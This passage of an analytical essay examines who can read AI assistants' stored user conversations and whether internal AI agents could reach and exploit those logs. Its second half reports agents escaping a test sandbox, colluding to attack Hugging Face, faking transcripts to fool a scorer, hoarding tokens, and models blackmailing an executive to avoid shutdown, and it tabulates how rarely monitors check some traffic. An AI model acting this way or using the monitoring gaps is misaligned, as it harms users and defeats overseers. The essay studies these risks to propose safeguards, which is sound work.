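These tests would measure how accurate the models are, but not how much a developer depends on them. To show that, the developer would have to publish how often staff open the original conversation before banning an account, how often they then reject the model's description, and how many cases they close after reading only a summary. Anthropic's rule against automatically banning accounts on the basis of Clio clusters is a good start. But if reviewers almost never disagreed with the summaries, even in test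 cases planted with wrong ones, the models would in practice be making the decisions.

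## Who can open an individual conversation?

An analyst who works with clusters never sees Bramwick's press release, but the developer's staff and contractors, lawyers in a court case and the police could open it. The more often these people read individual conversations, the weaker the claim that developers learn about general patterns rather than individuals.

OpenAI gives access to user content only to people who need it for their work, trains them in security and privacy first, and logs every time someone opens it. Its rules allow access for four purposes: investigating abuse, providing support, handling legal matters and improving models. The table mainly covers OpenAI because more is known about its practices.

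| Reader | What leads them to a conversation | What they see | Details removed first | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | A flag, a report or an investigation | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time | None stated | Usually about a warning or ban; no promise to mention a flag that staff dismiss |
| Support staff | A request for help or a fault in the product | Whatever the problem requires | None stated | No separate notice promised |
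| Quality reviewers | Selection from the chats of users who have not opted out | Up to a whole conversation, plus a summary of the user's memories | The username and whatever a privacy filter catches | A general statement on a help page |
| Courts and opposing lawyers | A lawsuit | One user's chats or a large sample | Identifying details in a sample; whatever the judge redacts in one user's chats | Notice before disclosure, where legally possible and appropriate |
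| Police | Legal process or an emergency | Account details or full chats, depending on the request | None stated | At Anthropic, notice unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency |
| Intruders | A security flaw or a leak | Whatever the flaw exposes | None | Possibly nothing until someone discovers the leak |

### Safety and support staff

Safety reviewers can learn the most about an individual user, and users cannot opt out of their reviews. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI may review temporary chats for abuse even though it does not train on them, and that Google may have people review some chats from users who have turned off activity saving. It also reports that Microsoft tells Copilot users they cannot completely opt out of human review, because it has to investigate suspected violations. This is reasonable, since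 people who break the rules would be especially likely to opt out.

The user finds out about a safety review if it ends in a warning or a ban. If a classifier flags the CV of Bramwick's colleague and a reviewer finds it harmless, the colleague will probably never know anyone read it.

Support staff may open a chat when a user asks for help with an account, or when they are tracing a fault that affects the product. Business customers have stricter terms. OpenAI's staff may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a conversation with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it, according to a guide by the privacy software company Usercentrics.

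### Project Lily

Quality reviewers matter more to this dispute because they read ordinary conversations that nobody has flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. OpenAI's rules mention sending "select portions of content" to outside companies for annotation, but Cox found that reviewers could receive whole conversations.

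The contractors summarise what the user was trying to do, then criticise several possible replies and rate each from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's report. The aim is to make ChatGPT flatter people less, use fewer emojis and write more plainly. The contractors also mark down replies in which ChatGPT claims to have had personal experiences. They flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, and the project is separate from safety review, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

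The reviewers are therefore judging ChatGPT and not the user, but to rate a reply they have to read the user's question, even if it is about something as private as a divorce.

To protect users, OpenAI hides usernames from reviewers and uses Privacy Filter to remove names and contact details before they see a conversation. It used the same filter in its usage study. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", especially in short conversations.

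If it left Bramwick's name in the press release, the contractor would learn about the failed trial before the company's investors did.

### What a summary of memories adds

The reviewers also see, above the prompt, what the internal documents call a "user memories summary", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

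This lets one reader see information from several sessions. Memory could let an assistant connect the Bramwick employee's question about selling shares with the earlier press release, and the summary could let a contractor do the same.

A summary also makes it easier to identify someone whose name the filter has removed. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. Suppose one user in 1,000 lives near Copenhagen, one in 100 works in drug development and one in 100 has twins. If these facts are independent of each other, only about 90 users fit all three:

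900,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 90

A fourth fact that is true of one user in 100 would narrow the group to about one person. Each fact might come from a different conversation, and no single conversation would identify the user. A filter that checks for names and phone numbers could let all four facts through.

OpenAI probably includes the summary because ChatGPT may have used the memories in its answer, and a reviewer who could not see them would have trouble judging whether the answer suited the user. Meta described a similar arrangement to Fortune (2025), saying that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may have access to some of it. OpenAI could reduce the risk by showing reviewers only the memories that affected the reply.

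The summary covers only one account, so a contractor who reads it can connect the separate parts of one person's life but not what different people have written.

### What the companies told their users

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a help page that lists improving model performance as one reason for human access. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice before the article appeared.

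But the notice is easy to miss. The setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and its name refers to improving the model but not to people reading chats. Turning it off does not protect earlier chats from review. After Cox's report, OpenAI changed its opt-out page, but Tom's Hardware found that the new text still didn't mention human readers.

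A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. In some of the prompts, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential, according to International Business Times.

European law may require more of OpenAI. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them at that point who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone from it. OpenAI therefore could not use the missing usernames to justify not telling users about contractors, though it could still argue that the help page told them.

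Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve Claude. It said this applies to users who have opted in through the "Help improve our AI models" setting. International Business Times contrasts this with OpenAI's default but overstates the difference, because ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes Anthropic's terms as now allowing the company to train on chats "unless you opt out".

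Anthropic describes stricter limits on who reads chats. According to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates chats from identifiers such as the user's email address before any review, and only a small number of people involved in training have access. Google is the most direct of the three, stating in its Gemini privacy information that humans review some saved chats.

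### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

Courts can require a developer to hand over users' conversations. Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2025 that OpenAI could have to produce users' most sensitive chats in a lawsuit, and called this "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

The largest example is the case in which The New York Times accuses OpenAI of training on the newspaper's articles without permission. The case now includes other news organisations and authors. *OpenAI's big privacy problem* (Mink, 2025) describes how the court's 2025 preservation order covered even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under this order ended in September 2025.

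The news organisations then asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for the plaintiffs' work and hand over only the conversations that matched. A magistrate judge rejected this in November, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce the whole sample.

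OpenAI argued that the other conversations were irrelevant and that disclosing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. The magistrate judge replied that they could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' articles, which matters to OpenAI's fair-use defence. A sample of only matches could not show how common such answers are.

Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. He considered it adequately protected because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the logs. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. They had, but most probably did not intend to share them with the newspaper's lawyers.

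The sample's share of OpenAI's logs is unclear. Lee says the 20 million sampled logs were 0.5% of a total in the tens of billions, but 20 million is 0.5% of 4 billion. If the total was at least 20 billion, the sample was at most 0.1%.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) presented the dispute to users as an attack on them. It complained that the newspaper was demanding 20 million private conversations, although OpenAI had offered that number. The company's objection to disclosing unrelated chats was still reasonable.

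The dispute has since moved to what OpenAI kept and what it could search. In July 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, Moreno (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The sanctions could prevent OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. At the start of November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

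If the accusation about the search tools is correct, OpenAI could find particular text in its logs more easily than it told the court. That would support the view that a developer can find out what its users have written when it has a reason to look.

The plaintiffs' lawyers will probably search the 20 million conversations with software and read only a few thousand, because reading them all at a minute each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 185 people. Users whose conversations are read cannot prevent it and may never find out.

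### One user's chats in public

The order in the Tumbler Ridge case concerns a single user, but it lets anyone read her chats. OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed because of the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The police had been notified and took no position, and the province, which is suing OpenAI, opposed keeping the chats sealed.

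Corley agreed to remove only the instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who described herself as a troubled minor are a central issue in the case, CityNews reported.

She held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, which leaves open whether another company could show it with better arguments. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, users' chats would have less legal protection than their emails.

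In ordinary civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where this is legally possible and appropriate. This gives users a chance to object, but it is less useful in a case like this one, where the user is dead and the company she confided in is the defendant.

### Requests from governments

Police and other agencies ask for far fewer conversations, though their requests are increasing. A content request is a legal demand, such as a search warrant, for what a user and the assistant wrote. A non-content request covers details such as the user's name and email address. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the source for 2026, gives only the number of requests received.

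| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to these requests, or fewer than one in ten million users. It complied with most content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, so an agency can't always get data by claiming that lives are at risk.

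Anthropic notifies users when a government agency requests their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or the situation is extraordinary, such as an emergency. It also encourages agencies to ask its customers for the data instead. An agency can ask Anthropic to preserve an account's data while the agency seeks a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. A user could delete a chat during the preservation period without knowing that the company was keeping a copy.

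Anthropic reports national security requests a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

The table leaves out cases that the developer itself refers to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, more than 800 times the number of content requests it received. Many of these reports could concern uploaded images rather than conversations, but they still show that government requests are a poor measure of how much user content leaves the company.

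### Chats that leaked

In 2025, a sharing feature made nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations searchable on Google. Users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box to let search engines find it. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, OpenAI did not dispute the number, called the feature a short-lived experiment and removed it. By then, a researcher had copied the conversations and given 404 Media access to them.

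These users had at least formally agreed to publication. Users of ChatGPT's Mac app had not agreed to anything similar when an engineer discovered in 2024 that the app stored their conversations unencrypted on their computers. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that a hacker could have read them with no effort, but the hacker would first have needed to get into each user's computer. The discovery did not show that anyone had done so.

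Neither case involved a break-in at OpenAI's log store, which would expose far more people. Human review increases the number of companies that could suffer a breach. OpenAI pays the Project Lily contractors through Mercor, an AI-training company. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach unrelated to Project Lily, according to International Business Times.

### Rare for each user, routine for the company

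The developers' defenders can point to real controls, since only authorised people have access, software removes many personal details, and the police obtain chats from very few accounts. Critics can reply that hundreds of people read strangers' conversations as a full-time or part-time job, and that many of those strangers do not expect it.

Both could be right. Suppose Project Lily employs 500 contractors who each work 20 hours a week for 50 weeks a year and review four conversations an hour. They would read two million conversations a year:

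500 × 20 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000

If every conversation came from a different user, about one ChatGPT user in 450 would have a chat read each year. Someone who used ChatGPT for five years would have about a 1% chance of having a chat read. These inputs are guesses, and other plausible values would give between 400,000 and seven million conversations. But even at the lowest figure, human access is too common to be called exceptional, at least for consumer chats at OpenAI. The claim that developers learn only patterns is therefore false for the company as a whole, even if it is true for its analysts.

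OpenAI could replace this estimate with an actual count, because it says it logs every access. Its transparency page gives numbers for government requests and child safety reports, but not for conversations opened. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes figures for user notices and moderation actions, but neither set of figures would show how many harmless conversations people read in the process.

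The most useful figure would be the number of conversations opened each year, broken down by purpose and by whether the reader was an employee or a contractor. If OpenAI reported 50,000, nearly all opened after a safety flag or a request for help, access would be rarer than Cox's account implies. If it reported several million, mostly unflagged chats, the critics would be right that access is routine.

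OpenAI should also publish how many different users these conversations came from and how many of the conversations contractors saw with a summary of the user's memories. An outside team could then take 1,000 of the filtered conversations, with their summaries, and try to work out who wrote them. If the team identified ten people, then at the same rate contractors could identify about 20,000 users a year from two million conversations.

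## Could an AI agent working inside the developer reach and exploit the logs?

Developers now use agents internally to write code, run experiments and operate the company's computers. An agent able to query the logs could read far more of them than Project Lily's contractors do, and compare what different users had written. To exploit the logs, it would need access to them, an aim its developer does not share, and enough time to use what it found before someone stopped it.

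Each condition needs its own evidence, because an agent with full access may do exactly what its developer wants, and a badly behaved agent may run on a machine with nothing valuable to take. An "aim" here is a result that the agent's actions consistently work towards. It need not involve feelings or a plan that continues after the current task.

### What internal agents can open

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its platforms ran about 30,000 agents at a time. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude writes about 80% of the company's code and that people's capacity to review it has become the main constraint. OpenAI reported that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026 as more staff used its coding agent, Codex, though the company's computing power had also grown.

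An agent that fixes bugs needs code and a test machine, and usually has no reason to read what users wrote. But some of the developer's models are used to read conversations. Clio's extractor reads them, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to work through the records of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 check contractors' stored chats after discovering that a safety filter had been off for eleven months, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). So at least some of Anthropic's models can read stored conversations. The risk depends on which agents have that access and how freely they can choose what to read.

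OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about which staff may open users' chats. Neither appears to have published a similar rule for its AI agents or a count of the conversations they open.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to answering this question, but they address a different danger, sabotage. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. The February 2026 risk report lists eight ways this could happen, including hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data and a model copying itself out of the company, but none of them is about users' stored conversations.

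This doesn't mean Anthropic has ruled the danger out. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, Anthropic considers only the most catastrophic outcomes under this heading. An agent that leaked one person's medical history would do serious harm, but far too little to count as one of those outcomes.

The security measures in the August report concentrate on the model's weights. Some of the ten that ai.rud.is lists, such as dividing the network into separate parts and requiring hardware security keys, would protect any sensitive data. Others are much less useful for protecting conversations. For example, a limit on how much data can leave the company makes it hard to steal weights that fill hundreds of gigabytes, but it would do little to stop a leak of Bramwick's failed trial, which can be described in one sentence.

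An accident at Anthropic shows how an agent can get more access than anyone intended. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs running on the cluster. Staff found out because of the missing jobs.

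Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The published accounts do not identify the sensitive resources. If an investigator with access to account-linked Clio results had set up an agent in the same way, the agent could have reached users' conversations, unless other controls protected them.

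### Getting access without permission

An agent might also break through the barriers around it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests did this twice, first to attack another company and then to take over part of OpenAI's research systems.

The second break-in is more relevant to the logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents in a supposedly sealed test environment used a publicly known software flaw to take control of the machine they were running on. They then moved through connected systems and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. They also obtained login tokens for several services, including the one that stores passwords and keys for OpenAI's cloud systems.

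OpenAI states that the July activity had no impact on customer data. If that is right, the agents did not reach the log store, but the report doesn't explain why. They may have been unable to reach it, or they may have been able to but not tried, since nothing in their task concerned users. Only the first explanation would show that OpenAI's defences had worked. The report also does not describe what the stolen tokens could have given access to.

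OpenAI hired outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also asked independent researchers to study the agents' behaviour, but only up to 13 July, so their remit did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the extent of the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on the second condition. It describes what the three independent researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

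OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days.

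The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have records of other ExploitGym runs that would show this. About 700 agents joined the attack on its servers. They gained administrator access to some of its systems, read private data and downloaded private code.

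Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, at least one agent refused after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

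These agents started out as isolated from each other as users' sessions are. Within hours they had pooled what they knew and begun assigning each other work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Separate copies of a model can therefore combine what they know, even when the developer has tried to prevent it, if they have a shared place to write.

### Does cheating on a test count as a different aim?

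The mildest reading is that the agents were only trying to pass the evaluation. OpenAI calls their actions a by-product of trying to solve it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The written reasoning supports this reading, but that is little reassurance about the logs, because an agent could search them without having a grudge against users or a long-term plan. Suppose a developer tested an agent on predicting the results of drug trials. The agent could improve its score by searching the logs for users who already knew the results, including the Bramwick employee. Its actions would then work towards a high score rather than the good forecasts the developer wanted.

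OpenAI's training seems to have encouraged this sort of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to different inputs. The agent found a way to reach the program itself, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often during part of one of the model's training runs.

Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

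OpenAI argues that customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. In preliminary experiments, running the test with the instructions and software from its Codex product reduced attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their earlier rate. But the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without those protections. Developers often use such models internally, so results for the finished product may not apply to agents working inside the developer.

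Models also behaved this way in other tests. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs (about 8%), the models took action against real targets on the internet, ai.rud.is reports. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

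Anthropic has also seen milder examples in ordinary work. According to its report, quoted by NDTV, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and, in internal pilot use, aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and services. An agent that collects tokens to finish a coding job could gain access to data it was not supposed to have.

### Blackmail in an invented company

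The attack on Hugging Face targeted computers. An earlier Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models would use private information against a person. The models had access to that information from the start, and the study examined what they did with it.

Each of 16 models from several developers played an email assistant at an invented company. The model had a goal, such as promoting American industry, that conflicted with the company's new strategy. It read in the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval.

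Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Critics called the scenario contrived. The researchers accepted that they had left the model few options, and that placing the affair so close to the threat might have made blackmail look like the expected next step. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming AI relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a clear theory and described models in overly human terms.

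Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The opposite pattern would be expected if the models had merely been playing along with an obvious test. The difference doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in a real job, because it may have had other reasons to behave differently in the two groups of runs. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

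Later Claude models resorted to blackmail much less often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported almost no blackmail in this kind of test, but also that the model often recognised that it was being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model would get the same score whether it behaved well because it had learned not to blackmail people or because it had recognised the test.

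The experiment shows that models in 2025 could use private text as leverage when they were under strong pressure and already had the text. It didn't measure how often an internal agent would search for such text.

### Whether any incident involved users' conversations

None of the incidents described here is known to have involved a developer's stored conversations with users.

| Incident | What the agents reached | How the developer found out | Users' conversations |
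|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Servers, private code and datasets, and the staff messaging platform | OpenAI linked its agents to an attack that Hugging Face had announced | None reported |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July 2026 | Administrator rights and login tokens | A security alert | No impact on customer data, according to OpenAI |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic, reported August 2026 | A cluster with very sensitive resources | The jobs were missing | None reported, but no monitoring record exists |
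| Pilot use of Opus 4.6 at Anthropic | Authentication tokens | Anthropic's observations of the pilot | None reported |

The messaging platform is the closest parallel because it holds private conversations between Hugging Face's employees. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents accessed the platform but does not say that they used anyone's messages.

### Why an agent might want the logs

Even an agent with no interest in users might find three useful things in their conversations. The first is credentials, such as the passwords and access keys people paste into chats when they ask for help with software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for credentials elsewhere. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others to use.

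Conversations could also give an agent leverage over people, as the emails did in the blackmail experiment. An agent might be able to use the account data attached to a chat to identify and contact the user. Some of those users could be the developer's employees, who may use the assistant for private matters.

An agent could also compare flagged and unflagged chats to learn something about what the developer's classifiers catch and miss. Of the reasons an agent might want the logs, this one has the strongest precedent, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how an automated judge would assess them.

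### What stands in the way

An agent can read only conversations that the developer has kept. If its account lacks permission to query the log store, the agent has to obtain another account or break in. Encryption protects the conversations from an agent that copies the stored files without the key, but an agent that controls a service allowed to read them can use that service to decrypt them. If the customer held the keys, an option OpenAI is developing for businesses, even an agent that controlled OpenAI's storage couldn't read the text unless it got the customer's system to release the keys.

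The volume of conversations is an obstacle only for some purposes. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and the message board, and they had to rely heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. An internal agent trying to understand millions of conversations in that depth would need an enormous amount of computing power, which someone would probably notice. But an agent looking for Bramwick's press release would only have to search for the company's name.

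Monitoring is also more likely to catch a long search than a short one. Anthropic's monitors check some kinds of internal AI traffic more thoroughly than others. If a monitor checks a share p of requests at random, the chance that it checks at least one of n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to an agent that needs only five requests. The shares come from ai.rud.is's account of the August report, which covers February to July 2026.

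| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of five requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | The model's output | All | 100% |
| Other extended reasoning with tools | The model's output | 5% | 23% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | 76% |
| Other requests with tools | Input and output | 0.2% | 1% |
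| All remaining traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.1% |

Anthropic would therefore probably check the work of an ordinary coding agent, but it could easily miss a short search by an agent running on unusual software. Even at the 0.2% rate, an agent that made 1,000 requests would have an 86% chance of being checked at least once.

The monitor can miss problems in what it checks. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week after software has filtered out likely false alarms. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that its monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally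 running agents with weaker protections.

Investigators can use access records to reconstruct what an agent read, unless the agent can alter those records. The agents in the July incident worked hard to alter theirs. They learned to run one command while their transcript showed another, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they noticed were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

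OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate record, but neither report says that they do. A developer could trust its logs more if the log store kept its own record of every request on a system that the agents could not change.

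### How long an agent would have

OpenAI's agents worked much faster than the people responsible for them. They gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of its servers. They had reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

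*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) emphasised that OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package store. They took the store offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later.

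On each occasion somebody noticed something but did not recognise how serious it was, so detection was only part of the problem. OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

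Stopping an agent within an hour could still be too late to protect the logs. A developer can shut down and rebuild a compromised server, but if an agent has already sent the news about Bramwick's trial to an outsider, the developer can't make it secret again. Limits on where agents can send information therefore matter more here than a fast response.

### Evidence that would settle each condition

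Developers could settle the question of access by publishing a short list of the types of internal agent they run. For each type, they should state whether it can open original conversations, summaries or only clusters, and how many conversations those agents opened in the past year. Some details would help attackers, but an outside reviewer could check those in private. Anthropic already allows this for its sabotage reports, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report.

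A developer could also place invented conversations in the log store, each containing a fake password that no legitimate task would require. Any attempt to use one would show that something had read the conversation. OpenAI is adding similar decoys to its research systems, though it does not mention the log store. A year with no attempt to use the passwords would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether agents were unable to reach the conversations or had no reason to. A security team should therefore also try to reach the conversations using only an ordinary agent's permissions.

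Testing the second condition requires an experiment on how agents behave. The developer could build a copy of the log store filled with invented users, give agents difficult or impossible tasks that its contents would help to solve, and count how often they searched it without authorisation. The experiment should use the same models, instructions and software that the developer's staff use internally. The number of runs has to match the scale of use. If one agent in 10,000 misbehaved, a platform with 30,000 agents would have about three misbehaving at a time, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Models may recognise such tests, so the developer should also report how often their written reasoning mentions that they might be in one.

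Investigations of real incidents could provide evidence that artificial tests cannot. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of its training led to the behaviour. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded both questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report argued that the terms were too restrictive for OpenAI to take full credit for an independent investigation, and that a law might be needed to compel access after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues, though, praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

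The third condition is the easiest to test. A security team could instruct an agent to find one invented secret in the copied log store and send it outside the company. The team would not warn the staff on duty. The developer would then publish how often the secret got out and how long it took someone to stop the agent. If the secret got out in even a few of 100 attempts, the developer should keep agents that can read conversations off any network with outside access.

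## What would the logs give to whoever held them?

If a manager, a thief or an AI agent got hold of a developer's log store, their gain would depend on how much of the information in the conversations they could not have worked out for themselves.

Reasoning can replace a lot of information. An analyst who noticed that Bramwick had cancelled an order and lost two senior scientists might guess that its trial had failed. But reasoning works by ruling out possibilities that don't fit the evidence, and sometimes too many remain. A random password of 24 letters and digits has about 10⁴³ possible values, and no outside evidence makes one more likely than another, so anyone who wants the password has to get it from a person or machine that has it.

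Plans and meetings are easier to guess. If a chief executive is choosing between three buyers for her company, a well-informed outsider might often pick the right one, but could not be sure until she acted or told somebody. An outsider who has no evidence that two people met can only estimate how likely it is that they did. A more intelligent model would need fewer clues than a person, but it would still need some.

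### What people type

The Stanford team found that over half of the Claude conversations it could assess involved consequential tasks. Anthropic adds that people were most likely to bring such tasks when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. The Stanford figure measures how important the tasks were, not how much users revealed, since someone can ask how to contest a will without naming anybody.

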